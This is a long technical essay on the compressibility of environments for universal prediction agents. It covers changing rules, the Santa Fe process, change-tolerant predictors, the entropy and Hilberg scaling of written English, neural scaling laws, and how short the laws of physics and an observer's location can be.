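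This happens, for example, in a sequence with a single 1. Let T be the number of steps taken by the longest-running program of at most a million bits that eventually stops. The sequence has a 1 in position T and zeros everywhere else. If n is less than T, a short program given n can print the first n terms, which are all zeros. If n is at least T, another short program can run all programs of up to a million bits for n steps and put the 1 at the latest time when any of them stopped. Each program might take 150 bits. But a single program that works for every n needs about a million bits, because it has to determine T, and anyone who knows T can find out which programs of up to a million bits ever stop.

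C_k stays small until cycle T and then jumps to about a million, while the lenient measure barely changes. But T is far beyond any agent's lifetime. Within the 2^32-cycle agent lifetime that Hutter uses, a program can encode the time of a single change in at most about 42 bits.

### The Santa Fe process

So far, each new rule has been a large table that replaced the previous one. A world can also reveal small facts one at a time and never change them. The mathematician Łukasz Dębowski devised such a model in 2002 and called it the Santa Fe process. Hutter later rediscovered it in work on machine learning, as Dębowski notes in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025).

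The world contains an endless list of facts z_1, z_2, z_3, .... Each is one bit, which is set by a coin flip and never changes. In each cycle the agent receives a pair (n, z_n), the number of a fact and the fact itself. The number n comes up with probability proportional to 1/n^α, for some α greater than 1, regardless of what came before. Dębowski calls the list of facts the knowledge and the series of numbers the narration. Facts can appear in any order and any number of times, but a repeated fact always has the same value. A fact therefore adds one bit of surprise when it first appears and none after that.

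For α = 2, fact 1 comes up in 61% of cycles, fact 2 in 15% and fact 100 in about one cycle in 16,000. If fact n comes up with probability p_n in each cycle, the probability that the agent has not met it after k cycles is (1 − p_n)^k. This is close to zero when p_n is well above 1/k and close to one when p_n is well below it. Roughly the first k^(1/α) facts have p_n above 1/k, so the number of facts the agent has met grows as k^(1/α).

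With α = 2, adding up the exact probabilities gives about 1.38 · √k different facts in k cycles, or about 5,700 in 2^24 cycles. The agent meets a new fact about every 14 cycles around cycle 100, but only about every 5,900 cycles around cycle 2^24. With α = 1.25, rare facts come up more often, and the agent meets about 816,000 different facts in 2^24 cycles.

The agent also learns the common facts without gaps. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, shows that the probability of missing at least one of the first m facts is at most

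m · exp(−k / (ζ(α) · m^α))

where ζ(α) is the sum of 1/n^α over all n. This is tiny unless m is close to k^(1/α). Dębowski uses it to prove that the length of the unbroken list of known facts also grows as k^(1/α), up to smaller factors, with probability one. For α = 2 and k = 2^24, the agent typically knows about the first 1,400 facts without exception.

### Whether the facts are rules or noise

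Suppose the facts belong to the rules of the world. The environment then gives the pair (n, 1) the probability p_n if fact n is 1, and zero otherwise. A program that calculated these probabilities would reveal every fact on the list. No finite program can contain infinitely many coin flips, so the environment is uncomputable. Dębowski calls a stationary process perigraphic if the number of algorithmically random facts one can infer from a record of it grows as a power of the record's length. A stationary process is one whose probabilities don't change over time. He proves that every perigraphic process is uncomputable.

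C_k is infinite from the first cycle here, because the first input could mention any fact, and an environment that agrees exactly with μ has to get all of them right. This is too strict, since most facts won't come up for a very long time. The guarantee becomes more useful if the comparison environment ν may differ from μ. Let D_k be the average extra surprise of ν over k cycles compared with someone who knows μ. The surprise of ξ exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits, so with inputs coded as bits

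total squared error over k cycles ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · (K(ν) + D_k)

Now let ν assign even odds to each fact the first time it comes up and predict it correctly afterwards. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can do this. The extra surprise of ν is one bit for each new fact, about 5,700 bits in 2^24 cycles. The total squared error is then at most about 2,000, or 0.0001 per cycle.

This ν is also what one gets by averaging over all possible lists of facts. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) points out that the averaged process is computable. The same world therefore has two descriptions, and for α = 2 and 2^24 cycles they compare as follows:

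| | Facts belong to the rules | Facts are chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Rule complexity | infinite | about 100 bits |
| Noise from the choice of numbers | 39.6 million bits | 39.6 million bits |
| Noise from the facts | none | 5,700 bits |
| Limit on total squared error | 2,000 | 35 |

ξ makes the same predictions in both columns. The limits differ because the left column compares ξ with someone who knows every fact in advance, while the right column compares it with someone who knows only how the facts arise and has to learn the facts, as ξ does. The compressibility assumption holds easily in the right column, where no new rules appear.

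The replaced tables can also be treated as either rules or noise. A program of a few hundred bits can specify that a new table of 1,000 coin flips arrives at every power of two. Described this way, the world has short rules, and its tables are noise that lasts for a while. Hutter's second and third statements can therefore describe the same world, depending on whether events with lasting effects count as part of its rules.

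One difference between the descriptions is whether the rules determine long-run frequencies. If the facts are fixed, the rules determine whether the share of cycles that bring the pair (1, 1) tends to 61% or to zero, but if the facts are chance events, the short rules don't. A stationary process is ergodic if such shares always tend to the same values. Dębowski cites a standard theorem that every stationary process is a unique mixture of ergodic ones. An observer who watched a single history forever and counted how often everything happened would arrive at one member of the mixture, here the process with fixed facts, and would never see the other lists that chance could have produced.

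*A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) warns that we must choose a description before measuring how much one part of a record reveals about the next. If the description averages over the possible facts, that amount grows as a power of the record's length, because the earlier part reveals facts that come up again later. If it instead treats the facts as part of the rules, an observer who knows the rules learns nothing about the later part from the earlier one.

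Dębowski proves a lower limit on the average surprise of any prediction method. The limit holds for every process of this kind in which each fact carries at least some fixed amount of information that the others don't reveal. For someone who has seen the first t cycles, the average surprise in a later stretch exceeds the long-run entropy rate by at least that fixed amount times the number of new facts per cycle. For α = 2, the excess is about 0.69/√t bits per cycle. The numbers don't have to be independent, as long as the narration is stationary and ergodic.

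In one variant, the facts can also change, with each occasionally switching between 0 and 1. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) reports that the power law survives if the switches are rare enough. If they are frequent, the last known value of a fact that rarely comes up will often be out of date by the next time it does.

### Predictors built for change

The universal mixture handles changing rules automatically, because it contains programs that change their predictions at particular times. A practical predictor needs a way to do the same with less computation.

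One approach divides the history into segments and applies a simple base model to each. Since nobody knows where the rules change, the predictor averages over many possible divisions. Frans Willems's method averages over all of them, but its running time grows with the square of the history's length. For 2^24 inputs, it takes about 3 × 10^14 steps. Other methods save time by following fewer divisions. For example, "Live and Die" coding keeps only about log t of them at time t.

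Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, use only divisions that arise from repeated halving. Let ρ be the base model and let PTW_d be their predictor for a stretch of up to 2^d inputs. Then

PTW_d(x) = ½ · ρ(x) + ½ · PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) · PTW_(d−1)(second half of x)

The predictor gives half of the weight to the possibility that nothing changes in a stretch of inputs. It gives the other half to splitting the stretch into two equal parts and applies the same rule to each part. There are 458,330 possible divisions of 32 inputs, but the formula makes it unnecessary to list them. For n inputs, the running time is of order n log n, or about 4 × 10^8 steps for 2^24 inputs, and the predictor needs to store only about log n intermediate results.

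Changes rarely fall exactly at a halfway point. The method may have to cut a history of 2^24 inputs into as many as 25 pieces to fit one change at an arbitrary place. This restriction on where it can cut adds a factor of about log n to the guarantee.

Suppose the inputs are flips of a coin whose bias changes from time to time. As a base model, Veness and colleagues use an estimator that gives the next bit a probability of (b + ½)/(n + 1) of being 1 after b ones in n flips. With a constant bias, its extra surprise over n flips is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or 13 bits for n = 2^24. Putting the three schedules into their guarantee for a changing bias gives:

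| New bias at cycles | Extra surprise at most | Per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 6,500 bits | 0.0004 bits |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, ... | 684,000 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1, 101, 201, ... | 16.8 million bits | 1 bit |

The limit is again useless when there is a change every 100 cycles, because a predictor that always gives even odds never loses more than one bit per input. A bias is much simpler than a table of 1,000 rows, so the loss here comes mainly from finding the changes. Not knowing the length of the history in advance adds only about 14 bits.

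The method can also switch among a fixed set of models. With 1,024 equally weighted models and 2^24 inputs, its surprise exceeds that of the best sequence of switches by at most 300 bits per segment. Directly stating the time of a switch and the new model would take 34 bits.

Veness and colleagues tested the method on simulated coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at random points, averaging over 50 runs. It had the lowest extra surprise when changes were few. When changes were many, another method that follows more divisions did slightly better but took about five times as long. They also built the method into a file compressor and tested it on a standard collection of files. It helped most with files that weren't text. For a file of geophysical data, the compressed size fell from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte.

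Partition tree weighting can follow only changes that its base model can learn. It also restarts the base model in each segment, so it gains nothing when a new rule closely resembles the previous one. If one row of the 1,000-row table changed, the base model would have to relearn the other 999. The universal mixture has neither limitation, and the regret bound ensures that its total surprise is never much higher than that of partition tree weighting.

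Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, doesn't need to divide the history into segments. The paper replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that is easier to handle, the size m of the smallest straight-line program for a sequence. Such a program builds a string in steps, each joining two strings from earlier steps, so repeated passages add few steps. Kosoy's predictor uses a standard compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. On a sequence of length n, it makes at most on the order of m log n mistakes, where m may keep growing with n, and it uses memory of the same order.

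For example, suppose a world repeats a patternless block of 1,000 bits and switches to a new block at every power of two. Each block takes about a thousand steps to build and a few dozen to repeat, so m is at most about 26,000 after 2^24 bits. Without the unknown constant, the upper limit on mistakes is about 620,000 (3.7% of the bits) for the predictor and about 25,000 (0.15%) for the universal mixture.

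## Written language as a record of a growing world

In all the examples so far, someone chose the rules in advance. Nobody knows the rules behind written language, but it is one of the longest and best-measured records of the real world, so we can use it to test Hutter's three statements. The agent here only reads, and its history is a series of characters.

### How much of English is noise

In 1951 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text from the previous N. He used their guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds on the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a character when the previous N are known. He thought it levelled off at around N = 100, and he estimated it at about one bit per character. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King got tighter bounds by asking people to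 bet on the next character.

A language model does the same guessing task, but it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its average surprise can't be lower than the true entropy, because wrong probabilities raise the average. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's figure.

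The estimate falls when the model is given more of the text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the results on web text were within Shannon's bounds. But the surprise per character kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of the plateau Shannon expected. Part of the decline came from tokens that became almost certain with enough context. Poems were harder to predict, but their surprise per character did seem to level off.

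If the conditional entropy of English eventually fell to zero, the complexity of a text would grow more slowly than its length, and Hutter's first statement would be false for text. The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg suggested in 1990 that the entropy does fall to zero. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he replotted a dozen of Shannon's data points on logarithmic scales, saw roughly a straight line, and conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows like √n. The uncertainty about the next character would then fall like 1/√n. If it were one bit after 100 characters, it would be a tenth of a bit after 10,000. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline, though their data don't rule out an eventual limit of zero.

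*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the surprise that no model could remove from web text at 0.46 bits per byte (0.317 nats), with a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits. The text dates from August 2026, which reduces the chance that the models had already seen it in training. At 0.46 bits per byte, a book of a million characters would contain about 57 kilobytes of noise, since an English character usually takes one byte.

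Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. This agreement doesn't prove that they have reached the true entropy because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, models can share errors that can't be found by comparing them with one another. The remaining surprise is therefore only an upper limit on noise. For example, a thousand digits of π count as about 3,300 bits of surprise if a model doesn't recognize them.

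Text is also weak evidence of how noisy an agent's other inputs are. A writer who describes a room leaves out nearly everything a camera would record, and an editor removes many of the accidental details that remain. The result is mostly what people thought worth telling, in a grammar they share.

### How short the rules can be

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress data into a file whose length is almost exactly the model's total surprise in bits. If the model averages one bit of surprise per character, a text shrinks to an eighth of its usual size. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) found that large language models compete with standard compressors on text, and also on images and sound, which they had never seen in training.

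Later results for sound are less impressive. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) compared Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to FLAC, the standard audio compressor. On one collection of 8-bit recordings, the language models reduced the data by a factor of about 1.8, while FLAC did not reduce it at all. On another, the language models reached a factor of about 3.5 and FLAC reached 3. FLAC did better in nearly all other cases, including every test with 16-bit sound. The larger language model often did worse than the smaller one. Training on text therefore seems to help only a little with compressing sound.

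These figures leave out the model, which the recipient needs to unpack the file. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, add the model's length to that of the compressed text, as in the two-part descriptions of the noisy camera's record. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes if each parameter takes 16 bits. At one bit per character, the totals are:

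| Original text | Compressed text | Text and model | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0.125 GB | 14.1 GB | 1,413% |
| 16 GB | 2 GB | 16 GB | 100% |
| 1,000 GB | 125 GB | 139 GB | 13.9% |
| 20,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 2,514 GB | 12.6% |

If its parameters count toward the compressed size, the model is useless for compressing a single library shelf, but their size hardly matters when it compresses a large part of the web. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size depends on the amount of data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) doesn't count the parameters because their size becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text.

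The training data of current models are easily large enough. OLMo 2 1B, one of the models Scheibner and colleagues tested, has a billion parameters, or about 2 gigabytes. It learned from 4 trillion tokens, which is roughly 19 trillion characters at the average number of characters per token they measured for web text. The model is almost 10,000 times smaller than the data. This supports the compressibility assumption for the regularities the model has learned. It puts no limit on the complexity of the true distribution, because the model cannot distinguish noise from rules that matter too rarely for it to learn.

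### Coding the text while the model trains

Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding transmits text without sending the model. The sender and recipient start with identical untrained models and the same training program. The sender compresses the first block of text with the untrained model. The recipient decompresses it, and both then train their models on that block. Their models stay identical because they make the same random choices during training. The sender compresses the second block with the improved model, and so on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the recipient ends up with the trained model even though the sender never transmits its parameters.

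The first blocks take many bits to encode. OLMo 2 1B distinguishes 100,278 tokens, so a model that assigns them equal probability needs about 16.6 bits for each token in the text. As training continues, the number falls toward a few bits per token. The total number of bits for all the blocks, plus the length of the training program in bits, is an upper limit on the complexity of the text. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that this total is also an upper limit on the complexity of the data and the trained model together, because the procedure produces both.

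*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for a recipient who already has the images. The 60,000 training labels take about 199,000 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of that. A neural network's parameters can take far more than 199,000 bits, so sending them with the labels could easily make the message longer than the uncompressed labels.

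Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the surprise during training above its final level. On a graph of surprise against the amount of data, this excess is the area between the learning curve and the final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) therefore treats a model as simple if it needs few examples to learn. The area is small for one sentence repeated over and over, because the surprise drops at once. It is also small for random characters, because the surprise never drops. Finzi and colleagues caution that the method is not rigorous. For example, a wasteful training program could make the rules look longer than they are.

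Prequential coding also resembles the situation of a universal agent, which starts without knowing any English. A model already trained on much of the web is more useful for measuring the entropy of English, but the result then leaves out the extra bits needed to encode text while the model is learning the language.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Under Hutter's third statement, the rules can keep growing. For text, researchers usually study a related quantity, the information that two adjacent blocks share. This is the number of bits by which reading the first block lowers the average surprise of the second. If there were only a fixed set of simple rules to learn, making the first block longer would soon stop helping much to predict the second. For a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias, the shared information grows only logarithmically with block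 length.

Hilberg's conjecture in its modern, relaxed form is that for text it grows as a power of the length. Suppose the entropy of n characters is

H(n) = h·n + A·n^β

where h is the entropy rate and β lies between 0 and 1. Two adjacent blocks of n characters then share

2H(n) − H(2n) = (2 − 2^β) · A · n^β

bits. The noise term h·n cancels, so the relaxed conjecture is compatible with Hutter's first statement. Hilberg's original version is the special case in which h is zero and β is one half.

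Counting how often each block occurs can't give a reliable estimate of the entropy of long blocks. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* explains that estimating H(n) this way takes a sample of about 2^H(n) characters. For blocks of 100 characters, at one bit per character, that is about 10^30 characters, far more than people have ever written. All estimates for longer blocks therefore depend on a model or compressor.

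Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, used the language model Llama 3.1 405B. They compared the surprise of the second part of a passage when the model had read the first part with its surprise when it had not. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, the difference grew roughly as a power of the length over thousands of tokens. Together with the earlier estimates that they and Dębowski cite, the exponents are:

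| Method | Length of text | β |
|---|---|---|
| Human guesses | up to 100 characters | 0.5 |
| Statistical estimators | up to 200 symbols | 0.82 |
| Compression programs, 2015 | millions of tokens | 0.95 |
| Compression programs, 2016 | billions of tokens | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | thousands of tokens | 0.6 to 0.83 |

If β is 0.8, doubling the length of the blocks multiplies the shared information by 1.74.

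Both main methods have known biases. A compressor that starts with no knowledge of English takes a long time to learn it, and what it learns late in one block looks like information shared with the next. For example, *Hilberg Exponents* reports that estimates from Lempel–Ziv compression, which exploits repeated passages, wrongly grow roughly as a power of the length even for a simple source with a fixed number of parameters. The paper also describes another code that does distinguish such a source from language. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite bias from language models. A model that misses some connections between distant passages underestimates the shared information more in long texts than in short ones, so the fitted exponent is too low.

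A simpler measurement is the information shared by two single characters at a distance d. Scheibner and colleagues found that in web text it falls only as about d^(−0.12) and is still detectable at distances of thousands of characters. Chen and colleagues show why this can't replace the measurement on blocks. They constructed two families of artificial sources in which the information between single symbols falls in the same way, but the information shared by blocks grows as a power of block length in one family and only as its logarithm in the other.

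### Facts and words

Dębowski has connected Hilberg's conjecture with what texts are about. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) proves that the number of independent facts a text describes is roughly less than the number of distinct words it uses. The theorem counts only lasting facts that texts describe repeatedly, as in the Santa Fe process, so it holds even though a few words can be combined into countless sentences.

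The facts form a list of bits that no program can compress. A text describes the first U facts if one fixed program can read all of them off from it. For quantities that grow as powers of the text's length, the theorem puts the exponents in this order:

facts ≤ excess complexity ≤ shared information ≤ words

The excess complexity is K(x) minus the entropy, averaged over texts. The entropy doesn't count the facts, because they are part of the true distribution, but a program that prints the text has to include them, so the average excess is at least about U bits. The second inequality holds because information that a text keeps using appears in both of its halves.

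The third inequality requires a definition of a word that does not depend on spaces. If a monkey types letters and spaces at random, the frequencies of the resulting "words" also follow a power law, although the text describes nothing. Dębowski uses models that predict each character from the previous k characters, based on frequencies in the text itself. He takes the smallest k for which the best such model has a total surprise no greater than K(x), and counts the distinct strings of that length as words. For the monkey's text, k would normally be zero, so the only "word" is the empty string. A model of this kind can carry information from one half of a text to the other only in its table of frequencies. The size of that table depends on the number of distinct strings, so that number limits how much information the halves can share.

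The proof assumes a finite alphabet, an entropy rate above zero and a complexity that does not decrease over time. It also relies on K, so nobody can calculate these word counts exactly. Dębowski concedes that for texts of moderate size, his strings are usually shorter than real words.

If the shared information grows as n^0.8, a text ten times as long can describe at most about 6.3 times as many facts, and possibly far fewer. Dębowski notes that arbitrary word shapes could also explain Hilberg's conjecture. Nobody can predict the spelling of "zebra" before seeing it, but anyone who has seen it can recognize it afterward. The growth would then come from human conventions and wouldn't require an endless supply of facts about nature. The two explanations are compatible, and the numbers of words and facts could be similar if people tend to invent a word for each new concept. Dębowski leaves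 open whether human culture describes incompressible facts at a power-law rate, because the answer depends on how much randomness the physical world contains.

### What falling losses reveal

A common formula, named after the language model Chinchilla, describes how a model's loss, or average surprise, on new text depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

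The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that E is the entropy of natural text.

Including such a constant fits the data better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, which all learned from the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error almost ten times larger. But the value of the constant, E, depends on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial E for computer code, while a formula called Farseer gives one close to zero. Estimating E also means extrapolating to infinity, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*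 (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates from small models to large ones.

*Scaling Laws for Code* also offers a theoretical argument for a limit of zero, which is that a long enough passage occurs only once, so only one token can follow it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a record of a hundred coin flips is also almost certainly unique, yet the next flip is still uncertain.

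Even an exact value of E would include more than noise. Encrypted messages in a corpus would add to E, even though a short key would decrypt them. New facts could add to it too. Suppose every million characters of text reveal 10,000 bits that nobody could have foreseen, such as election results and the names of new companies. These bits would add 0.01 bits per character to the loss forever, so E would include them along with the noise, even if later texts kept referring to them.

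The terms that shrink are more informative about what remains to be learned. Dębowski proved that if the amount longer texts reveal grows steadily as n^β, the excess loss can't fall faster than D^(−(1−β)). For β = 0.8, the exponent b is therefore at most 0.2. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095, within this limit, though Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary widely between studies. The area between the loss curve and its final level, which estimates how much the model has learned, then grows as D^(1−b). With b = 0.2, a model would learn about three times as much from four times as much text.

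*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from two measurements on the text. The first is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as the context length n grows. They found that the excess over this limit falls as n^(−0.325) in TinyStories, a collection of short stories, and as n^(−0.265) in Wikipedia articles. In Hilberg's conjecture, these rates correspond to a β of about 0.68 and 0.74. The second measurement is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with their distance, and its exponent is 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for Wikipedia.

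A model can use a connection between distant tokens only if their correlation stands out from chance variation in the training data. That variation shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the amount of data. For the stories, the usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2·0.88)), so a thousand times more data makes it about fifty times longer. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss falls as a power of D, with a predicted exponent of 0.325/(2·0.88), or 0.185, for the stories and 0.141 for the Wikipedia articles. The losses of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch agree well with both predictions, although the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens.

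In this theory, the statistics of the text never change, and the loss keeps falling because more data make weaker and more distant connections detectable. A loss that falls as a power of the amount of data therefore does not prove that new rules are appearing, since the model may still be learning existing ones.

### A fixed grammar and growing knowledge

Pan and colleagues combine all three of Hutter's statements in one model of text. Each sentence expresses a piece of knowledge. A grammar with a fixed number of parameters turns it into words, and the random choice among possible phrasings is the noise. The stock of knowledge can grow forever. After n sentences about K different pieces of knowledge, the next sentence introduces a new piece with probability

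(c + αK) / (n + c)

where c and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise it returns to an old piece, usually one that has already come up often. The number of different pieces then grows roughly as n^α.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Pan and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor's average excess surprise per sentence, after N sentences, is at most of order

C₁/N^(1−α) + C₂/N

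The first term comes from learning the knowledge and the second from learning the grammar. With α = 0.8, a thousand times more text reduces the first term only to about a quarter of its size, but the second to a thousandth. A learner therefore soon masters the grammar and spends most of its later effort on rare facts.

Their experiments with artificial data show the same order. When facts about individuals appeared with frequencies that followed a power law, models learned the common facts first, and small models never learned the rarest ones. When all facts were equally common, the loss did not follow a power law in model size. It stayed nearly flat up to a critical size and then dropped sharply.

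The experiments test what follows if knowledge grows in this way, but they cannot show that the knowledge in real texts does. A power law alone is not enough to infer this, as TinyStories illustrates. Its stories were written by two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each a program of fixed length, so no new rules appear however many stories it writes. Yet over the few tens of tokens that Cagnetta and colleagues could test, the uncertainty in these stories falls in much the same way as in articles that people wrote about the world.

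## An observer inside a universe with short laws

Hutter made his compressibility assumption about the physical world, which he described as noisy but with simple computable rules. Physicists can write down almost everything they know about those rules as a few equations and about 20 measured constants. That supports the assumption, but an agent is part of the universe and receives inputs from only one place in it.

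### How long the laws are

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives one of the few serious estimates of how long the laws are. He combines the standard model of particle physics, which covers every known phenomenon except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity. The equations and constants fit on about one page, the definitions of the symbols on a second, and the basic mathematics of numbers and sets on a third. Hutter estimates that a program that simulates the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and conjectures that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long.

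Hutter calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess. Nobody has written the program, and the combined theory is probably inconsistent. String theory might unite the theory's two halves, but he expects a program for it to be about as long, because it would have to specify how the extra dimensions fold up.

The constants make up little of the total. The blog post *Our simple little universe* first allows ten bits for each constant, enough for three significant figures, then notes that the order of magnitude must also be recorded. With five more bits for that, 20 constants take 300 bits. Online discussions often put all of physics at about 500 bits, but with little argument. That would leave perhaps 200 bits for the equations and all the mathematics they depend on.

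The difference between 500 and 160,000 bits hardly matters for the compressibility assumption. The agent in Hutter's illustration exchanges 65,536 bits per cycle, so by the third cycle its history is longer than even the ten-page program. A history of 2^40 bits is about seven million times as long as that program.

A constant of nature could have infinitely many digits that no program can calculate, but Hutter points out that observations of finite accuracy require only finitely many of them. In many models, n observations justify about ½ log₂ n bits per constant, which is 20 bits for n = 2^40. The rules would then keep getting longer, as Hutter's third statement allows, but a history a million times longer would add only about ten bits per constant.

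The estimate also assumes that a program can simulate physics at all. Müller (2017) notes in *Law without law* that nobody has identified a physical system that computes something a Turing machine can't. Quantum computers may be much faster at some tasks, but they compute the same functions.

### The starting state and chance events

A simulation needs a starting state as well as laws. The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and even one arbitrary bit for each would make the description of the starting state far longer than any record an agent could collect. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that no such list is necessary because, in Müller's summary, the quantum state of the universe at or shortly after the Big Bang had a very short description. Adding the laws and the time elapsed since then gives a description of the present state. Even in Planck times, units of about 5 × 10^(−44)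 seconds, the age of the universe takes only about 200 bits to write down.

Tegmark relies on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Tegmark's short description covers all the branches. An observer sees only one, and specifying that branch takes one bit for every quantum event with two equally likely outcomes. In other interpretations, the same bits count as noise.

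The starting state may be complex, but this needn't make an agent's rules long. The environment μ can assign probabilities to the possible starting states, as with the doubling map. The details of the actual starting state then count as noise, and the agent learns the ones that affect its inputs.

### Why a part can be more complex than the whole

A universe with a short description can contain things that take longer to describe. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a few lines of code can draw. An image of one tiny region requires the same code plus the region's location. If the location needs two coordinates of 100 decimal digits each, it adds about 660 bits.

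Borges's library of all possible books is a more extreme case. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to a typical book are as long as its text. In general,

K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(location of the part | whole) + constant

Specifying the location of a part within a whole may take a few bits or as many bits as the part contains. In Arbital's example from physics, if the laws produced a multiverse deterministically, printing all of it would require only the laws, but printing just the Earth would also require a huge number of bits to specify its location.

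### Locating the observer

Hutter therefore counts the observer's location as part of a theory. In his formal version, one program q prints the universe as a long string, like a high-resolution film of everything that ever happens. A second program s reads this string and prints what one observer sees. It contains the observer's position, orientation and powers of perception. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter chooses the one with the smallest

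length(q) + length(s)

For a probabilistic theory, he adds −log₂ P(o), where P(o) is the probability the theory assigns to the observations o. This term is the number of bits needed to encode the noise, as in his inequality for K(x).

Locating an observer within our universe takes little information. Hutter numbers the stars in order of formation. About 3 × 10^22 have existed, so the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Another 3 bits single out one of eight planets, and 33 bits single out one of seven billion people. Coordinates would take more, about 330 bits to give a place in the visible universe to the nearest meter and a time to the nearest second.

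For an agent with the noisy camera described earlier, the parts compare as follows:

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws and constants | 16,000 to 160,000 |
| Time since the Big Bang | 200 |
| Sun, planet and person | 111 |
| Camera noise in a history of 2^40 bits | 8.9 × 10^10 |

Numbering the stars works only if the laws determine which stars form. If early quantum events determined where the galaxies would be, then the Sun's existence, the Earth's coastlines and the spelling of English words are all chance outcomes. They belong in the noise term, although they stay fixed during an agent's life, like the facts in the Santa Fe process. If the rules take 160,000 bits, Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error to about 55,000, but only relative to a predictor that also has to learn the coastlines from the inputs.

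The same accounting explains why astronomers were right to stop placing the Earth at the center of the universe. In a model with the Sun at the center, s has to convert the planets' positions into what someone on Earth sees. Hutter prefers the Sun-centered model if it saves more bits in q than this conversion adds to s. If one model gets more of the data wrong, he adds the length of a list of corrections to that model's total.

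### Theories that contain everything

The location becomes expensive when a theory contains too much. Hutter considers the binary numbers written one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 ...

Written one after another without spaces, the natural numbers form a single string that contains every finite string, including any digital film of our universe. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can print it, so as a theory of everything it is far shorter than physics. But it predicts nothing, because every possible continuation of the agent's history also occurs somewhere in the string. The program s, which finds the right place in the string, needs as much information as the history itself. It can store the history bit by bit, or it can use a theory of physics to compress it, in which case the string of all numbers is unnecessary. An endless series of coin flips has the same defect.

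Hutter considers Schmidhuber's universe, which runs all programs in parallel, to be the borderline case. If our universe is computable, this larger universe contains it, and the program that generates our universe specifies its location within the larger one. The total description is therefore only a constant number of bits longer than that of ordinary physics. This makes the theory nearly as good as whatever theory physicists discover, but it doesn't remove the need to discover that theory.

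Schmidhuber used Bayes's rule to infer which universe an observer is in. Each universe that contains the observer has a probability proportional to its prior. This rule alone would favor the string of all numbers, which is simple and contains every observer. Hutter removes that advantage by also counting the information needed to locate the observer within the universe.

Hutter also uses the universe of all programs to defend the preference for simple theories. Suppose an observer is equally likely to be in the universe of any program of at most L bits. Suppose also that the shortest program that fits the observations so far has l bits. Adding bits that this program never reads gives about 2^(L−l) programs for the same universe. A theorem shows that the total number of programs that fit is not much larger. If the shortest program that also gives a particular future has l′ bits, that future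 has a probability of about 2^(−(l′−l)).

Short programs gain their advantage from the many endings one can attach to them. The starting assumption doesn't directly favor them, since most programs of at most L bits are nearly L bits long. But the argument assumes that every computable universe exists and that choosing programs at random is the right way to choose among them. Hutter also considers only observers who see their whole universe, to keep the proof simple.

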